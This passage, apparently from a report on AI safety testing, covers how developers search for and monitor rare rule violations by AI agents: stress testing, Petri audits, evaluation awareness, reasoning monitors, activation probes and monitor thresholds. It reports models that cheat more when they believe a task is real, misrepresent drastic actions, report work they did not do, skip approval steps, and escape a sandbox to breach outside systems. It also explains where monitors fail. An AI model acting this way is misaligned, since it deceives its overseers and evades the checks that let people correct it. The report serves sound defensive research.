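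In the main experiments, the researchers asked Claude models for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used the scores from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

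The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that figure and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must typically have missed by a factor of more than a thousand. Many of these misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but much lower than the chance of any harmful answer at all. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword, the average error was only about 1.5-fold.

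Angell and colleagues used their more direct estimates of harm in a similar way. They measured the risk for 30 percent of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst risks among the rest. But they split the requests at random, so most of the unmeasured ones were probably rewordings of questions they had already measured, which is an easier test than a new kind of request would be.

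### When the line cannot be trusted

Extrapolation assumes that the worst unseen cases are more extreme versions of the worst ones seen. Hall's imagined trading agent, which deepens a crash only when another fund has to sell, would break this assumption. A line through the ten worst of a thousand calm days would predict practically no risk for 100,000 days, because none of the calm days shows what the agent does during a forced sale.

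The line can also fail when there is no hidden trigger. Jones and colleagues warn that a forecast from ten values is sensitive to which prompts were sampled, and that the sample may be too small to show how the extremes behave. A tester can partly check for this by using 100 of the tested cases to forecast the worst of 1,000, where the answer is known. If the method fails this check, the tester should not use it to forecast the worst of a million, though passing would not prove that the line continues.

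Jones and colleagues also drew their test prompts and later prompts from the same source. They note that real adversaries may adapt and that users may put models to new uses. In a market, rivals look for situations in which an agent behaves badly, while the agent's violation rate may change as it keeps learning.

The hardest case is a model that behaves well only on inputs it classifies as training. Wu and Hilton suggest defining an input distribution that gives nonzero probability to every input the model could receive in use, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action. Importance sampling would have to find the cue that changes the model's behaviour, which could be as hard as reversing a hash. Activation extrapolation would not have to find the cue, but researchers have so far tested this method only on single-token outputs from models with at most four layers.

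## How can rare violations be searched for before deployment?

Testers can search for rare violations by steering an agent into the situations where it seems most likely to break a rule. This can take minutes to find a failure that random testing would take days to find. But finding a violation does not show how common it is, and testers who find none may have searched in the wrong places.

The trading agent described earlier breaks a rule on a tenth of the days with a price shock, and shocks occur on 1 day in 1,000. A tester who picks days at random will need 10,000 days on average to find a violation, while one who tests only shock days will need ten. Testing 100 shock days will produce about ten violations, which may be enough to find the cause and fix it. To estimate the violation rate in use, the tester would still have to correct for the rarity of shocks, as importance sampling does.

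### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The founding study of directed search for learned agents, by Uesato and colleagues, tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 runs. At that rate, a tester needs over 300,000 random runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall, which is more runs than the humanoid had in training. One or two falls would also be too few to train a program to recognize what causes them.

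The researchers got more examples from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. They trained a neural network on those falls to predict how likely a starting situation was to end in failure. Then they tested the finished agent in the situations with the highest predicted risk.

| Agent | Reduction in runs needed | Time to find a failure at random | Time with the predictor |
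|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 198-fold | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 3,100-fold | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

The time saved was smaller than the reduction in runs, at roughly 150-fold and 770-fold, presumably because the search itself takes some computing.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situations as earlier versions of it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is "insufficient" if the final failures look nothing like the earlier ones. The assumption is reasonable for a humanoid, since an awkward starting position is hard for beginners and experts. It is much less safe for a winning objective, because cheating may take skill. An untrained trading agent loses money by placing orders at random, and it can't spoof reliably until it has learned that its bids move the price. The Road Runner agent that evaded its Blocker took 16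 million frames to learn how, so a predictor trained on its early deaths would have flagged the wrong part of the screen.

A tester could instead learn from an equally skilled but less constrained version of the agent. Byrd's unconstrained agent, for instance, could supply examples for testing the corrected agents. This would work only if any remaining manipulation by the corrected agents resembled plain spoofing.

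Google DeepMind (2019) describes a simpler search that needs no predictor. It varies the situation and keeps the variations in which the agent earns less reward. This makes sense when failures, such as crashes or falls, lower the reward. If the agent is rewarded for profit, the search would mostly find days when it loses money and would move away from violations that increase profit.

### Training an adversary to find the likeliest failure

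*Adaptive stress testing* trains an agent, the adversary, to make the system under test fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the procedure. At each step, the adversary chooses what the environment does next, such as how a pedestrian moves, and the system under test responds as usual. The simulator returns the probability of the environment's move and whether a failure has occurred. The adversary can be trained without access to the internals of the simulator or the tested system.

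The aim, as *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) states it, is to

maximise P(path), subject to the path ending in E,

where E is the set of states that count as failures. The adversary usually receives the logarithm of each move's probability as its reward. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward is highest for the likeliest path. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains what happens at the end of a run. If the adversary has caused a failure, it receives a constant, generally zero. If it hasn't, it loses an amount equal to the *miss distance*, which measures how far the system was from failing.

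Suppose a trading agent must never hold more than 1,000 shares. The adversary finds that one shock with a probability of 1 in 1,000 makes the agent break the limit, which scores ln(0.001) = −6.9. Three smaller shocks with a probability of 1 in 100 each have the same effect but score −13.8, so the adversary learns to use the single shock. Before it has caused any breach, its training is guided by the miss distance, which is how far the agent's peak holding falls short of the limit. A run that peaks at 980 shares loses fewer points than one that peaks at 940. The tester has to scale this distance carefully, because if each share counted for one point, missing the limit by three shares on an ordinary day would score higher than a real breach at −6.9.

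With a limit on shares, it is obvious how to measure how close an agent came to a violation. A ban on misleading other traders has no such obvious measure, and a recogniser's score would again be an imperfect substitute.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports using the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. In simulated encounters, the adversary found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. The researchers also ran a differential version of the test, which compared ACAS X with the older collision-avoidance system, TCAS. The results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. A trading firm could run the same comparison whenever it retrains an agent, to look for situations where the new version breaks a rule and the old one did not.

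*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the approach to self-driving cars. An adversary trained with deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than an older tree-search method, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

Even a perfect adversary would not measure the failure rate. The most likely path to a breach might have a probability of one in a million, while 10,000 other paths each have a probability of one in 10 million. Together, the other paths would cause a breach once in 1,000 runs on average.

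### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In a contest, an agent's opponents can also search for its failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go-playing systems. Their adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It was not good at Go by ordinary standards, and won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. In the best-known version, the *cyclic* attack, KataGo builds a ring-shaped group of stones and fails to detect that its opponent is about to capture the group.

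The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help and beat the programs consistently. Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs: training on hand-built positions, training in repeated rounds against new attackers, and changing the neural network's architecture. Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack, so the programs had learned to resist particular examples of it but not the attack in general. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be an easy case,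 because the task is narrow, the programs are far better than people on average, and playing against an opponent is part of the game.

An agent's average performance, even if excellent, shows only how it does against the opponents it usually meets. KataGo rarely failed against ordinary players but failed 97 percent of the time against an opponent that exploited its weakness, so no single failure rate describes it. Similarly, a market rival that discovers which pattern of prices makes an agent sell cheaply can keep repeating that pattern.

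KataGo blundered in these experiments but broke no rules. To search for violations, a tester could reward an adversary for provoking them instead of for winning. For instance, a simulated competitor could earn a point each time it persuaded a pricing agent to join a cartel. The results on defences also suggest that if a firm retrains its agent on the violations a search found, it should test the agent with a new search, because the agent may pass the old one only by having learned those examples.

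### Checking every case

An exhaustive check finds any violations that a search could miss, provided its model of the environment is right. A program starts from every possible opening state, works out every state that the agent and its environment could reach next, and continues until it finds no new ones. If none of these states breaks the rule, the agent cannot break it. This is practical for a small grid world. In a room of 100 squares, for example, an agent, a box and a vase have at most a million arrangements.

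The number of states multiplies with each new thing the program must track. Two more movable objects would raise the million arrangements to 10 billion. Rules about sequences are harder to check because the program must also track the agent's recent history. An agent with six actions has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 million billion, possible histories of 20 actions. Listing them at a million a second would take 116 years, even without including prices and other traders' orders. Engineers can group similar states together, which helps a lot when the rule depends on only a few facts, such as how many shares the agent holds. Even for Atari games, the study that tested 43 safety rules ran each agent from 30 starting points instead of checking every state.

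### Auditing language models with other models

A language-model agent can receive any text, so nobody can list every situation it might face. Developers therefore use other language models to search for situations in which it misbehaves. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Someone writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of what to investigate. A model called the auditor then invents a scenario, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception and other misconduct.

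Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) supplied 181 seeds, including new ones on collusion between agents. Anthropic ran every seed with two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts for each tested model, and three judges scored each transcript. The audits found, for example, that xAI's Grok 4 would take a drastic step nobody had asked for and then misrepresent it when questioned. A person could have thought to look for either behaviour, but writing and reading hundreds of conversations would have taken a long time.

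The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic points out that their absolute level depends on how many seeds give the model an opportunity to misbehave, which is largely arbitrary. Adding more seeds about cartels to the library would raise the collusion score even if the model had not changed.

Developers now use audits as part of the evidence when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would regard its results as neutral. Petri's third version can also use Bloom, a companion tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth.

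A good result in a broad audit does not carry over to every job. In July 2026, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the automated audit, but the model did not behave as well in the vending-machine contests. A firm that wants a pricing agent would learn more from 50 audit seeds about suppliers, refunds and rivals than from a general score.

### Are the failures realistic?

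A determined searcher can usually make an agent do something bad, but the situation may never arise in use. Adaptive stress testing guards against this by rewarding likely paths, although its probabilities are only as accurate as the simulator. The Go attacks are realistic, since people have used them to win. It is harder to tell whether failures found in audits of language models would arise in use, because nobody knows how probable an invented scenario is.

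Researchers can measure how realistic an audit looks to a model. They show the model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of these comparisons that the audit wins, so 50 percent means the model can't tell them apart. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) raised this rate by having a copy of the tested model criticise each move the auditor planned. The auditor then revised the move, and the copy chose the most convincing version.

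| Tested model | Ordinary audit | Audit with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The more realistic audits were still easy to recognise as audits, especially for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but they found a different kind of misconduct. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, after it had found documented wrongdoing, been bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody to turn to. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. This supports the objection, because some of the failures in the ordinary audits did depend on a contrived setting.

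The two Claude models, by contrast, behaved worse in the realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 had refused obviously harmful requests but went along with harm that was part of routine work or built up gradually. Opus 4.8 reported actions it had not performed and skipped approval steps during long tasks. An unrealistic search can therefore miss real failures as well as produce false ones, and the failures it misses are more like those a firm would encounter in ordinary business.

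Testers also face a trade-off between realism and persistence. Ahlqvist and colleagues used about as much computing as the realistic audits took to let the auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several lines of conversation. The worst of these conversations contained more misconduct than the realistic audits did, but looked much less like real use. The long search may suit a tester who wants a list of things that can go wrong, while the realistic one would be more useful for judging whether an agent is fit for a particular job.

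Some test scenarios look unrealistic however well the tester builds them. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. In audits of specification gaming, where the model had to fix a program but could not honestly pass one of its tests, the realism win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the rate stayed near zero with the same materials. Rewriting that scenario raised the rate to 15 percent, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3 percent. For a trading agent, the corresponding scenario is a market crash, which matters most and is also the scenario a model is most likely to take for a test.

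### What if the agent suspects a test?

An agent that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested will pass an audit and misbehave in use. Suppose a model cheats on 34 percent of tasks it believes are real and 7 percent of those it believes are tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a cheating rate of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 34 = 9.7 percent, less than a third of the 34 percent rate in use. More tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

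Models do sometimes suspect that they are being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models voiced suspicion in 17 to 21 percent of audits, and a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

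It is less clear whether suspicion changes what models do, but most evidence up to September 2026 pointed to small effects. The changes in *Petri 2.0* that made scenarios more realistic cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3 percent, while most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but Anthropic thinks this was because the bait was easier to overlook. Kissane and colleagues also found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 gamed the tests when the audits looked more realistic. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use internally, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. In CheatBench, agents that voiced suspicion cheated more often than those that did not.

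None of these results rules out a model that behaves differently only when it is nearly certain that a task is real. Kissane and colleagues raise this possibility. Their improved audits still lost two out of three comparisons, so such a model might have been equally cautious in the original and improved audits. There was also earlier evidence that test awareness can have a larger effect. OpenAI models trained against covert actions behaved better when researchers made them more aware that they were being tested.

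Tests may miss more violations in newer models if those models recognise the tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher at Goodhart Labs ran agents on a task with a planted way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring the agent's behaviour. Adding the line lowered Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57 to 53 percent, but lowered Claude Fable 5.2's from 34 to 7 percent. The test covered a single environment over a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but with a drop that large, tests that the model recognised would badly understate how often it cheats otherwise.

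Anthropic's researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and cheema argues that readers can't adjust their confidence in the audit without one. The 43 percent could include transcripts in which the model became more honest, ones in which it became more reckless because nothing seemed to be at stake, and ones in which it changed only some harmless detail.

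A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also cause problems in real use. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes labelled genuine conversations as tests, especially when they were harmful or strange. This mistake would matter most for a model like Fable 5, which relaxed its standards with customers it took to be simulated.

Testers may learn more from accidental flaws in a test than from planted ones. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of Goodhart Labs' own test environments, where the lab planted the flaws deliberately. But when peralice gave it a programming task from a public benchmark, it exploited accidental weaknesses in the scoring. It did some of the work where the scoring program didn't count it and tuned its solution to the specific test cases.

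## How can violations be caught while the agent is running?

A *monitor* can catch violations in real use by watching an agent's actions, its score, its written reasoning or the activity inside its neural network. Unlike a test, it covers the situations the agent actually meets. But it can catch only violations that leave a trace in what it watches, and it prevents harm only if a person or program responds in time. Language models that read agents' records now catch most familiar kinds of cheating, though in one study they raised more false alarms than correct alarms.

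### Orders and trades

Trade surveillance looks for sequences of orders that resemble known abuses. A firm could run a recogniser like Byrd's on its own agent and score the latest 20 actions each time the agent places or cancels an order. The earlier studies that Byrd reviews suggest that good records matter at least as much as the choice of classifier.

Leangarun and colleagues gave a neural network only completed trades. It could detect a "pump and dump", in which a trader drives up a share's price and then sells, but not spoofing, which is unsurprising because spoofers cancel their false orders before they become trades. Mendonça and colleagues had better data, from a Brazilian brokerage that gave each trader a consistent anonymous identifier. With these data, a decision tree designed by experts could pick out likely spoofing. Li and colleagues' classifiers identified the days on which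 spoofing had occurred in data from Chinese regulators. The regulators had already found and publicised those cases, so the result gives little idea of how many unknown cases the classifiers would catch.

The agent's owner has the best records. They list every order and cancellation under one name, and the owner can compare them with the firm's other contracts.

### Screens for collusion

Sellers can collude without sending any suspicious orders, so economists look for collusion in prices. A *screen* is a statistical test that identifies markets where prices look more like the result of an agreement than of competition. Common warning signs are prices that hardly vary and prices that stop following costs. Suppose three sellers with vending machines pay between $1.40 and $1.60 for a bottle, depending on the week. If they compete, they might charge about 10 cents more than they paid, so a 20-cent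 rise in cost raises the price by about 20 cents. If all three charge $2.15 every week, the price no longer depends on the cost. Sellers who rarely change their prices produce the same pattern even without colluding, so investigators can use a screen to decide where to look but not to prove collusion.

A screen for learned pricing agents could also look for the punishment that Calvano and colleagues' programs learned, in which a rival responds to a price cut with its own and prices then gradually rise again. Competing sellers also match price cuts, but they have less reason to raise prices again if costs have not changed. Successful collusion produces few price cuts, so this evidence may build up slowly. The screen would also miss a seller that draws its prices at random and never reacts, as in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' proof. To check whether such a seller could have earned more at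 other prices, investigators would have to estimate sales at prices it seldom or never charged.

A screen based on profit margins could be slow too, since margins at the German petrol stations that adopted algorithmic pricing did not rise straight away.

### Departures from a trusted policy

A firm that can't describe a violation can look for departures from behaviour it trusts. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on faulty rewards. In one task, agents controlled a car joining a motorway and were rewarded for the average speed of traffic instead of short journeys for everyone. The smaller neural networks learned to merge. The larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast but left the car's passengers stuck. The change came abruptly at a certain size, so the trend across smaller networks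 would not have predicted it.

The researchers then tested whether a detector could recognise the bad policies without seeing the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy, usually a smaller network whose results people had found acceptable but not excellent. The detector ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities the two policies assigned to each action. It took either the average difference over the run or the range (the largest difference minus the smallest).

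The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen bad policy got a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Task and fault in the reward | Average difference | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured in one place | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
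| Pandemic policy, political cost ignored | 59.5% | 88.1% |

With another formula for the difference, the average did slightly worse than guessing on the pandemic task, at 45.2 percent. No detector worked well on every task, and a firm would not know in advance which one suited its agent. The samples were also small. The 88.9 percent means that the detector correctly ranked 24 of the 27 possible pairings of nine bad policies with three acceptable ones.

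The average probably failed on the pandemic task because a policy can behave normally on most days and differ sharply on a few. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) had a similar problem with language-model agents. It first converted each step an agent took into a list of numbers, averaged the lists and looked for unusual averages. Averaging diluted the bad steps, and the method scored below 0.70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector misses few violations and raises few false alarms. Comparing the steps with the user's task raised the score to about 0.82. That version still ignored the order of the steps and performed poorly on records in unfamiliar formats, so *Trajectory Guard* then built a detector that takes order into account.

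A detector that flags differences from a trusted policy can also flag legitimate behavior. If a trading agent finds a better honest strategy, it will depart from the trusted policy, and the detector can't distinguish that change from spoofing. The problem grows as agents improve, because the trusted policy is deliberately limited to moderate performance.

One way to catch violations in an agent that keeps learning is to compare it with its earlier versions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that train on grades from a language model. An answer from an agent that has learned to exploit the grader may look fluent, and the shortcut becomes visible only when the answer is compared with those from earlier in training. The paper's detector first compares widely spaced versions of the agent, then searches the suspicious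 interval more closely. With 1,000 saved versions, checking every hundredth, then every tenth within one interval, then each one within a smaller interval would take about 30 checks. A trading firm could similarly compare its agent with the version that passed its original tests.

### Is the score earned?

An *evaluator stress test* checks whether an agent's higher scores persist when its outputs are changed in ways that should not affect the score. Suppose a language-model agent writes investment recommendations and another model grades them. After training, the average grade rises from 60 to 80. A tester rewrites the old and new recommendations in the same plain style, keeping every fact and argument, and has the grading model score them again. If the averages are now 58 and 63, only 5 points of the 20-point gain remain, and most of the improvement was in style.

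A firm runs the same kind of test when it hides its agent's bids from simulated traders to see whether the profit survives.

The result depends on whether the change is irrelevant. Cutting repetition from a recommendation may also remove an explanation that readers needed, so a person should check a sample of the rewrites. A stress test finds only the weaknesses it tests for. If the grader accepts a false claim in either style, the gain will survive the test even though nobody is better off.

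*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tests a broader set of automatic checks in 15 environments, including games and simulated robot tasks. Separate checks flag impossible scores, unusual sequences of actions, and a widening gap between the reward and the true objective. Measured against experts' labels on 2,156 episodes, 78.4 percent of the alarms were correct, and the checks caught 81.7 percent of the cheating. These results are respectable, but some of the checks had access to a separate measure of the true objective, and a firm with such a measure could often have trained its agent on it. Stress tests are attractive because they need only the score and a way to make harmless changes.

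### Reading an agent's reasoning and actions

Language-model agents usually write out some reasoning before they act, and another language model can read both the reasoning and the actions. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98 percent of the reward hacking in agents' logs but missed some subtle cases. They caught 71 to 81 percent of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but those examples were all artificial. They raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40 percent of their alarms were correct. That percentage would be lower in ordinary work, where violations are rarer.

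A monitor should read the actions as well as the reasoning. In CheatBench's protein task, Claude Opus 5 cheated just after writing reasoning that would have reassured a reader who saw nothing else.

These monitors also have to be switched on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current reasoning monitor, which was not running on those agents, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgment when it already understood the incident, but a day's warning would have left plenty of time to intervene.

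The evaluation group METR reported in October that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs when outside researchers began testing its system. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now monitors all such runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how well companies oversee their agents' actions, which could expose a gap in coverage before an incident does.

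Written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A network like Byrd's trading agent produces no text to monitor.

### Reading internal activity

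A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, on the way to each output. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Developers choose the weights using examples of good and bad behaviour. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe adds very little computation.

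Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has an interest in the result. The title also overstates the finding, because a signal can accompany cheating without the model knowing that it is cheating. For example, if agents cheat mostly on hard tasks, a probe might respond to task difficulty. It would then flag honest work on hard tasks and miss cheating on easy ones.

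A probe detects only what its developers chose to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool built from two language models. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

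The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods. A monitor would seldom have time to do this during a fast-moving incident. Lindsey writes that such tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be the primary defence.

Only someone with access to a model's internal activity can monitor it. A shop that rents a model over the internet usually sees only the model's text output, so it depends on the developer to run the probes.

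### Thresholds, reviewers and delay

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose how high a score triggers an alarm. For example, a firm's agents might commit 20 violations a day, and its staff might be able to review 200 alarms a day. If there are more than 200, the staff choose which ones to review at random.

| Threshold | Violations flagged | False alarms | Violations that staff find |
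|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 2,000 | About 2 |
| Middle | 15 | 150 | 15 |
| High | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The low threshold makes the monitor most sensitive but gives the worst result, because staff review only a tenth of the alarms. They would do much better if they reviewed the highest scores first. The low threshold would then do at least as well as the middle one, provided the scores put the same cases at the top. A firm that reports only the share of violations its monitor flags would miss these effects of review capacity and order.

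Delay can matter more than accuracy. The harm a monitor prevents is roughly

share of violations caught × harm still to come when somebody responds.

If a violation costs $1,000 a minute for an hour, a monitor that catches 95 percent of violations but takes 50 minutes to stop the agent saves an average of $9,500 per violation. One that catches only 60 percent but stops the agent after a minute saves $35,400. Spoofing can be over in less than a second, so a human reviewer can only gather evidence and prevent the next attempt.

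Automatic responses are faster. *TrajAD* (2026) checks a language-model agent's run as it proceeds and halts the agent before its next step if something looks wrong. This can interrupt a long scheme but can't undo the step that revealed it, so payments and file deletions need a check beforehand. Halting also makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one stops legitimate work. A firm could halt the agent only when the suspicion score is very high and send other flagged cases to staff.

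If a firm uses its monitor's score as a training reward, the agent can learn to get good scores instead of following the rule.

### Combining monitors

OpenAI's internal monitoring starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Layering can save money because cheap probes can examine everything, leaving the expensive work for suspicious cases. But if each layer receives only what the previous one flagged, a violation that the probes miss never reaches the later layers.

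Alternatively, several monitors can examine everything, and any of them can raise the alarm. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If two monitors each miss a fraction m of violations, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the fraction that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

If each monitor misses 10 percent of violations (m = 10 percent), 1 percent of violations get past both monitors when their misses are independent, and 5.5 percent do when the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The table also covers false alarms, assuming that each monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable cases.

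| Alarm rule and correlation | Violations missed | Acceptable cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either monitor, independent | 1% | 1.99% |
| Either monitor, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.50% |
| Both must agree, independent | 19% | 0.01% |
| Both must agree, correlation 0.5 | 14.5% | 0.51% |

Requiring both monitors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms if the monitors are independent, but removes only about half of them if the correlation between the monitors is 0.5. The "both must agree" rows also apply to a layered system, so its first layer needs a low threshold.

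Two language models that read the same transcript will probably make many of the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar data. A recogniser that sees only orders, a model that reads reasoning and a probe of internal activity are less likely to fail together, though all three might still miss a new kind of violation. A firm can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap by planting the same 200 known violations in the records each one examines. If each monitor misses 20, and 11 of those are the same, adding the second monitor reduces the misses from 10 percent to 5.5 percent. The firm can then judge whether that reduction is worth the cost and the extra false alarms.
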